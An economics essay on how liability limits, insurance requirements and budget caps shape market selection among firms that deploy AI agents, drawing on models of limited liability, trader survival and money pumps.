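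But the law could limit the insurance without limiting the liability. It could require 3 million euros of cover and leave the operator responsible for everything above that. The insurer would face the same maximum claim, and a wealthy operator would still have a reason to prevent larger accidents. Similarly, drivers in EU countries must carry a minimum amount of cover but can owe more.

This approach would also address much of the concern about new firms. A start-up worth 500,000 euros can't lose 30 million, so limiting its liability to 3 million does little for it directly. But having to pay 300,000 euros a year for required insurance might well keep it out of the market, and limiting the required cover would lower that premium.

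The argument about investment is stronger for a firm worth perhaps 50 million euros. One 30-million-euro accident could destroy most of its value, and investors may hesitate to fund the firm even though they can't lose more than they put in. If the firm then abandoned a useful product that no other firm could offer, its customers would lose too, as in Hou's model.

The European Parliament also suggested that member states set up temporary funds for exceptional accidents where the compensation due far exceeded its limits. A fund could give the 20 injured people in the earlier example more than 100,000 euros each. But it would give operators more reason to prevent accidents only if careless operators had to contribute more.

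## How much selection each kind of cap leaves

The seven cases differ in who bears the loss and who can address its cause. For cases without a software agent, the fourth column lists whoever could replace the people or equipment that did the damage.

| Case | Who pays below the cap | Who pays above it | Who could replace the agent | What happened to the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data bought on a fixed budget | Client | Nobody, or the client if the cap leaks | Client | Lost tiny sums |
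| Concert tickets bought by card | Customer, unless someone refunds her | Nobody | Customer | Would lose up to $900 |
| Knight Capital | Knight | Knight, because the cap failed | Knight | Its owners lost most of their money, then their independent company |
| Attack on Hugging Face | No spending cap measured the harm | Hugging Face and its users bore their own costs | OpenAI | Paused some training and faces lawsuits |
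| Oil drillers and chemical plants | The firm | The state and neighbours | The firm | Many small drillers left Texas once they needed a bond |
| The *Dali* | Owner, manager and their insurers | Maryland and other claimants, if the limit had held | Owner | Settled for $2.25 billion |
| Illinois bill on AI | Negligent developer | Victims, who would bear all of the harm | Developer | Nothing, because the bill stalled |

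Only Knight came close to leaving the market because of what its agent spent, and Knight's cap didn't work.

### How slowly a capped loss drives a firm out

Suppose two firms are the same size, and dealers exploit one firm's agent but not the other's. This costs the first firm a share s of its capital each year. If both firms otherwise grow at the same rate by reinvesting their profits, the first firm's size relative to its rival halves in

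ln 2 / s years

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69. That is 14 years if the agent wastes 5% of the firm's capital each year, and 139 years if it wastes 0.5%.

Profits also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with agents. Suppose such luck typically moves the two firms' relative growth by 20 percentage points a year, measured as a standard deviation. Over several years the waste adds up in proportion to time, while good and bad luck partly cancel and add up only in proportion to its square root. The waste therefore reaches two standard deviations, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance, after

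(2 × 0.20 / s)² years

This is 64 years for the 5% loss and 6,400 years for the 0.5% loss. After 14 years, the firm that wastes 5% still has roughly a one-in-six chance of being the larger of the two. For the firm that wastes 0.5%, the chance is 46%, so an observer can learn almost nothing about the two firms' agents from their relative size.

If an agent can spend at most B a year and the firm has capital K, a budget cap limits s to at most B/K. A company with 1 million dollars that gives its agent 5,000 dollars a year can lose at most 0.5% of its capital a year through the agent's spending. If it cuts the budget to 2,500 dollars, a rival needs at least 277 years to double its size relative to the company. The time before the loss can be distinguished from luck rises fourfold, to at least 25,600 years. A tight cap therefore leaves the whole loss with the principal but makes exit too slow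 to matter.

An insurer or payment company could learn much faster by comparing many firms. Averaging over 100 independent pairs like this one divides the noise by ten, so the 5% loss becomes detectable within about eight months. Detecting the 0.5% loss still takes 64 years. But this averaging doesn't happen automatically in a market, since each firm gains or loses only its own money.

Under a tight cap, most selection has to come from replacement, which doesn't depend on the firm's size. If somebody reads the receipt for a duplicate payment, it can reveal within days a fault that would take centuries to show in the firm's growth. But capped losses are the ones principals are most tempted to ignore, as Knight's narrow response to its earlier $7.5 million loss suggests.

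People can take a long time to stop even when they are losing their own money. *Learning fast or slow*, a study of day traders in Taiwan, finds that as a group they lost money after fees in each of the 15 years it covers. Traders who did poorly were more likely to quit, but many kept trading through long periods of losses.

New arrivals can also offset exits. If each year 100 careless firms enter a market and 5% of the careless firms already there fail, their number settles at about 2,000, even though each one eventually fails.

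A low rate of exit isn't necessarily bad. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) propose a measure of welfare for economies in which people hold different beliefs, and by that measure borrowing limits and other trading restrictions are sometimes desirable. A budget cap can likewise be worth having for the losses it prevents, regardless of its effect on selection.

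### A budget larger than the firm

So far the principal could pay for everything its agent was allowed to lose. That need not be true. Suppose a company has 100,000 dollars of its own, borrows heavily, and gives its agent a budget of 1 million. If X is again the loss without any cap, and the owners have limited liability, then

owners' loss = min(X, B, K)

lenders' loss = max(min(X, B) − K, 0)

If the agent loses 600,000 dollars, the owners lose 100,000 and the lenders lose 500,000. The budget cap has worked as intended, but most of the loss is still external. Once losses exceed the firm's own capital, the owners have no more money at stake, and the budget cap limits what the lenders can lose.

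Bad deployers exit very quickly in this case, because one bad run of purchases ends the firm. A budget cap keeps most losses with the principal and also quickly removes bad deployers only when the budget is close to the firm's capital. If the budget is much smaller, the firm bears the loss and carries on, and if it is much larger, the firm fails and others bear the losses it can't cover. Lenders can respond to this risk by charging more or lending less, which accident victims can't do.

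A household may survive for a different reason. *Speculation and Financial Wealth Distribution Under Belief Heterogeneity* (Cao, 2018) models people who can't pledge their future non-financial wealth, such as wages. Those with wrong beliefs always survive, because they keep that wealth however their investments turn out. Under some conditions, the over-optimistic ones even prosper by speculating. Someone who refills an agent's budget from her monthly salary is in much the same position. Even if the agent wastes every budget it gets, the losses won't force her to stop using it.

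### Selection that favours the careless firm

Selection can be strong under a liability limit and still produce worse firms. In the judgment-proof example, a yearly inspection costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point, which saves a firm with a $1 million limit only $10,000 a year on average. If an accident would do $100 million of harm, the inspection prevents an average of $1 million of harm a year, but a firm that skips it is still $40,000 a year better off.

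If a careless firm and its careful rival each have 1 million dollars of capital, the careless firm grows five percentage points faster each year that it avoids an accident. Accidents ruin one more careless firm than careful firm in every hundred each year. This leaves careless firms as a group with an advantage of about 4% a year, so they double in size relative to careful ones in about 17 years.

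The advantage of skipping the precaution takes longer to show in large firms. For a company with 50 million dollars of capital and the same limit, the 40,000 dollars saved each year is 0.08% of capital, and doubling the company's relative size would take nearly 900 years. Exit is too weak to reward such small savings, just as it is too weak to punish small losses. But a manager who sees that the precaution costs 50,000 dollars and saves the company 10,000 can drop it immediately, so replacement also favors the wrong choice here, and it works quickly.

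How low the limit is matters more than whether there is one. The firm will buy the precaution if

C ≥ cost of the precaution / reduction in the chance of an accident

which is 50,000 / 0.01, or 5 million dollars. At that limit the firm would bear only a twentieth of the harm, and it would still have reason to take this precaution. A precaution that costs 500,000 dollars for the same reduction is also worthwhile for society, but the firm won't buy it unless the limit is at least 50 million. A limit thus leaves firms with a reason to take cheap precautions and removes their reason to take expensive ones. That may be part of why a fairly small bond changed so much in Texas, though screening by sureties probably mattered more.

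The firm can also change the size of the risk. In Jacob and Spaeter (2014), *Large-scale risks and technological change*, firms that differ only in how much capital they have choose how much to produce and whether to adopt a technology that is safer but costs more to run. If all of them must pay in full for an accident, they all make the same choice, which is the best one for society. If liability stops at a firm's net worth, well-capitalized firms can still find it profitable to use the safer technology and bear the whole risk, but fewer firms do so.

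Firms that count on the limit also produce more in this model. Suppose each unit sells for $10 and there is a 10% chance of an accident that does $20 of harm per unit produced. A fully liable firm subtracts the $2 of expected harm from the price and chooses its output as if it received $8 a unit. A firm that would go bankrupt after an accident chooses as if it received the full $10, so it produces 25% more with the same technology. A company could likewise run so many AI agents that it could never pay for the worst outcome.

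*Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion* (Gollier, Koehl and Rochet, 1997) presents a model in which even a risk-averse firm always takes more risk with limited liability than it would with full liability. If the value of the firm with limited liability falls below a certain level, it will "bet for resurrection" by putting as much as it can into the risky project.

For example, suppose a gamble offers an even chance of gaining 1 million dollars or losing 3 million, for an average loss of 1 million. A firm worth 5 million would refuse it. A firm worth 100,000 dollars would end up with either 1.1 million or nothing, which averages 550,000, more than five times what it has. If the gamble fails, others bear 2.9 million of the loss. An owner who cares only about the average would take the gamble if the firm were worth less than 1 million.

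A firm that is losing money must pass through a range where its owners gain from gambling before it goes out of business, so losses don't simply remove firms with incoherent agents from the market. If dealers slowly take a firm's money by exploiting its incoherent agent, they also give its owners a growing reason to take risks with other people's money. The earlier finding that oil and gas companies pollute more as they approach financial distress fits this pattern, though it doesn't establish that the owners were gambling.

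### Incoherence and recklessness

The careless firm in the previous examples can be coherent. It has consistent preferences and estimates the chance of an accident correctly. A liability limit lets it profit from this sound reasoning by skipping the precaution, because somebody else will pay.

To separate the two faults, suppose that cyclic preferences cost a firm 30,000 dollars a year in money pumps, and that it faces the same choice about the 50,000-dollar precaution under the same 1-million-dollar limit. The expected yearly figures, leaving out the risk that all four firms share, are:

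| Firm | Money pumps | Precaution | Extra damages paid | Firm's total cost | Extra harm left to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, careful | $0 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Coherent, careless | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $990,000 |
| Incoherent, careful | $30,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $80,000 | $0 |
| Incoherent, careless | $30,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $990,000 |

The coherent, careless firm does best. The incoherent, careless firm comes second, 10,000 dollars ahead of the coherent, careful firm, because it saves 40,000 dollars on care and loses 30,000 to dealers through money pumps. In this sense, a liability limit can shield an incoherent policy. If the money pumps cost the firm 45,000 dollars, the savings on care would no longer cover the loss.

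The liability limit protects a careless, incoherent firm only against careful rivals. A coherent firm that is equally careless still has a 30,000-dollar advantage over it, the same as if both firms were fully liable. The limit's main effect is on care, because under full liability the two careless firms would have costs of 1 million and 1.03 million dollars, and both careful firms would easily beat them.

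A liability limit protects incoherence more directly when strangers bear the cost of the incoherence itself, as they did with the exhaust from Omohundro's circling car. But the same limit would protect a commuter who drove the same road to work for consistent reasons. The amount a deployer must pay depends on the harm and the limit, and the agent's preferences affect it only through the harm they cause.

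An agent can have perfectly consistent preferences and still give a lot of weight to strangers' safety. But it will cost its principal more to use than an agent that gives it no weight, at least for as long as the limit holds.

### Behaviour beyond the cap

Two agents can have identical records under a cap and behave very differently without it. Suppose one agent would stop trading with a dealer after losing 2,000 dollars, and the other would never stop. With a budget of 1,000 dollars, both lose 1,000. Their principals record the same loss, so competition gives neither agent an advantage. In the earlier formula, min(X, B) equals B for both agents because each agent's X exceeds B.

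Under a 1-million-dollar liability limit, a firm that does 10 million dollars of harm and a firm that does 10 billion each pay 1 million. If the policy that leads to the larger harm is even slightly cheaper to follow, the market favours it.

A budget cap prevents losses, but it also keeps anyone from finding out what the agent would have done with more money. Strangers bear the harm above a liability limit. That harm leaves evidence, so a regulator or a court can compare two firms even when their accounts look the same.

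A principal who raises an agent's monthly cap from 1,000 dollars to 100,000 doesn't know how the agent will handle the larger budget, even if it made no mistakes with the smaller one. The larger budget may attract dealers who previously had little to gain, and the agent may meet offers it has never seen. The principal could raise the budget in small steps or test the agent with simulated money first, though the agent may behave differently when the payments are real.

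### What the theorems on market selection require

All the calculations so far assume that markets move resources towards firms that make better decisions. Alchian and Friedman relied on this assumption long before economists began to test it formally, and the results support it only under fairly strict conditions.

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, study firms that can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. Suppose two firms have equally patient owners and one maximizes its profits. If that firm always earns at least as much as the other from the same investment, and keeps earning more by some fixed proportion, the other firm's share of capital eventually falls to zero in this model, as Friedman claimed.

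Two other results in the paper limit the argument. As profitable firms grow, their extra output changes prices, which can change which firms are profitable. The economy may then cycle without ever settling at an efficient outcome, even though only profit-maximizers are left. Once firms can raise money from investors, the selection result can fail altogether, because investors who wrongly expect a bad firm to do well may grow richer and go on funding it. Friedman treated outside resources as an exception, but they are ordinary for firms that raise capital.

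The theorem also concerns the profit that a firm keeps, so 40,000 dollars that a liability limit adds to that profit counts the same as 40,000 dollars earned by making a better product.

Firms that maximize profits may not be more likely to survive. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, a survey by Blume and Easley (2008), describes a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms face uncertainty. In the model, a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends will almost surely fail in finite time, while some other kinds of firm have a chance of lasting forever. If new firms are varied enough, practically all the survivors after a long time will be firms that did not maximize profits. A principal who copies the longest-lived companies could be copying their caution about paying out cash, which is little evidence of whether their decisions are coherent.

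### Traders with wrong beliefs

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) gives the main result for traders in financial markets. In complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event, a trader's long-run survival depends only on patience and the accuracy of their beliefs.

In a simple example from the 2008 survey, either event A or event B happens in each period, and traders can buy claims that pay out on one or the other. Each trader reinvests the same fraction of his wealth and divides it between the two claims in proportion to the probabilities he gives the events. When A happens, the ratio of two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to A.

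Suppose A happens half the time. One trader knows this, and another thinks the chance is 60%. The second trader falls behind by about 2% per period on average, so his wealth relative to the first trader's halves in about 34 periods. If he instead thinks the chance is 51%, his error is a tenth as large, but the halving takes about a hundred times as long, nearly 3,500 periods.

Reinvesting more can make up for such a mistake. If the trader who believes 60% reinvests 98% of his wealth each period and the well-informed trader reinvests 95%, the first ends up with nearly all the wealth. By the same reasoning, a firm with a wasteful agent could outgrow a better-run rival by paying smaller dividends.

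These theorems are limited evidence about incoherence, because Blume and Easley mostly assume that every trader is coherent. Their traders all maximize expected utility, and the accuracy of their beliefs determines which of them survive in the market. The trader who believes 60% loses his money even though his preferences are consistent.

Coherence alone doesn't restrict his forecasts either. The survey shows that any rule for forecasting the next event from past ones gives the same forecasts as some consistent set of beliefs. An observer therefore can't show from the forecasts alone that the trader is incoherent, without already knowing something about his beliefs. The 2006 paper does find that, other things equal, markets favour traders who learn by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, but this result depends heavily on the condition that their initial beliefs allow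 for the truth.

The results can also fail when markets are incomplete. In one example from the survey, two traders save by buying the same asset. One knows it will double his money, and the other wrongly believes it will triple his. This mistake makes the optimist save more. The well-informed trader starts with half of their joint wealth but has only 2.5% by the tenth period, and his share keeps falling towards zero. He can't profit from his better knowledge because there is no claim he could use to bet against the optimist.

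Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but missing markets are common. People whom a company's AI agent might harm have no practical way to trade on that risk, and a liability limit removes part of the legal claim that could have substituted for such a market. This failure differs from the one in the example, but both let a trader or firm prosper from behaviour that would lose them money in a more complete market.

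### Slow selection and lasting influence

Even where selection works in theory, it may take too long to be useful. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, models investors who misjudge how fast the economy will grow. If all investors have the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs can't survive in the limit, but with realistic numbers the process is "excessively slow". This agrees with the simple calculation for two firms. If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can come to dominate the market.

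A trader can also lose wealth without losing influence. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with a stock that pays between 0 and 1. Without any irrational trader, the stock's price is 0.50. It falls to about 0.25 when there is an irrational trader with almost no wealth who spends most of it on claims that pay out when the stock does badly. These claims are scarce and other people value them highly, so even small purchases have a large effect on prices. The stock's price falls to about 0.25 however close to zero the trader's wealth is.

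The example concerns asset prices, and harm to outsiders happens in other ways. But it undermines the assumption that a party becomes harmless as it becomes poor. Exit reduces a deployer's capital, but the damage its agents can do may depend much more on which systems they can reach.

### Markets that protect exploitable agents

Competition among dealers can protect an exploitable agent, whereas the coherence argument assumes that competition will expose it. Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that, for a wide range of inconsistent preferences, consumers in a competitive market never complete a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. A monopolist could exploit the same consumers.

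Laibson (2018), in the lecture slides *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives the example of a consumer who has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. He always gives extra weight to the present, so today he wants to eat twice as much as on each later day. He wrongly believes that tomorrow he will want to share what is left equally between the last two days. When tomorrow comes, he again wants to eat twice as much that day as on the next.

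A monopolist can exploit this change of mind by making an offer on each of the first two days that the consumer only just accepts:

| | One dealer | Competing dealers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

With one dealer, the consumer ends up with less food on every day and loses about 6% of the total. With several, the dealers compete by offering better deals until none of them makes a profit. The consumer trades away half a unit, then trades it back, and finishes with what he had at the start. He is equally inconsistent in both columns, but he loses nothing in the second, so the market does not select against him.

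The storage agent from the first example might benefit similarly. If several dealers competed to swap its contracts, the fee would probably fall from a dollar towards the cost of the paperwork, though the agent would still pay that cost on every swap. The theorem doesn't prove that the fee would fall, because it covers people whose preferences change over time and requires that their enjoyment on one day doesn't depend on what they consume on another. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers an alternative condition that also prevents a money pump. In an earlier version of their paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading has costs, money pumps are plausible only for people who are wrong about their own future behaviour. The consumer with the food is one such person, and an agent that doesn't foresee its next swap might be similar.

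Someone protected from money pumps can still make bad trades. Laibson gives another example in which competitive trading takes a consumer from 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units to 3, 2 and 1. The total is the same, but he is worse off by his preferences on each of the three days. Competition also does surprisingly little for buyers who misjudge what products are worth. If their errors follow a bell curve, going from ten sellers to a million cuts the sellers' mark-up by only about two-thirds. Sellers have little reason to correct the errors, since better-informed buyers are less profitable.

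An agent's loss can therefore depend on what it is mistaken about. Laibson imagines someone who would pay 10 million dollars for an apple because he thinks eating one will save his life. He pays the normal price, since many farms sell apples. But if he thinks only one farm's apples will save him, and the farmer knows it, the mistake becomes extremely expensive. An agent that pays a seller twice for the same company filing may be making the second kind of mistake, if it believes only this seller can give it what it needs.
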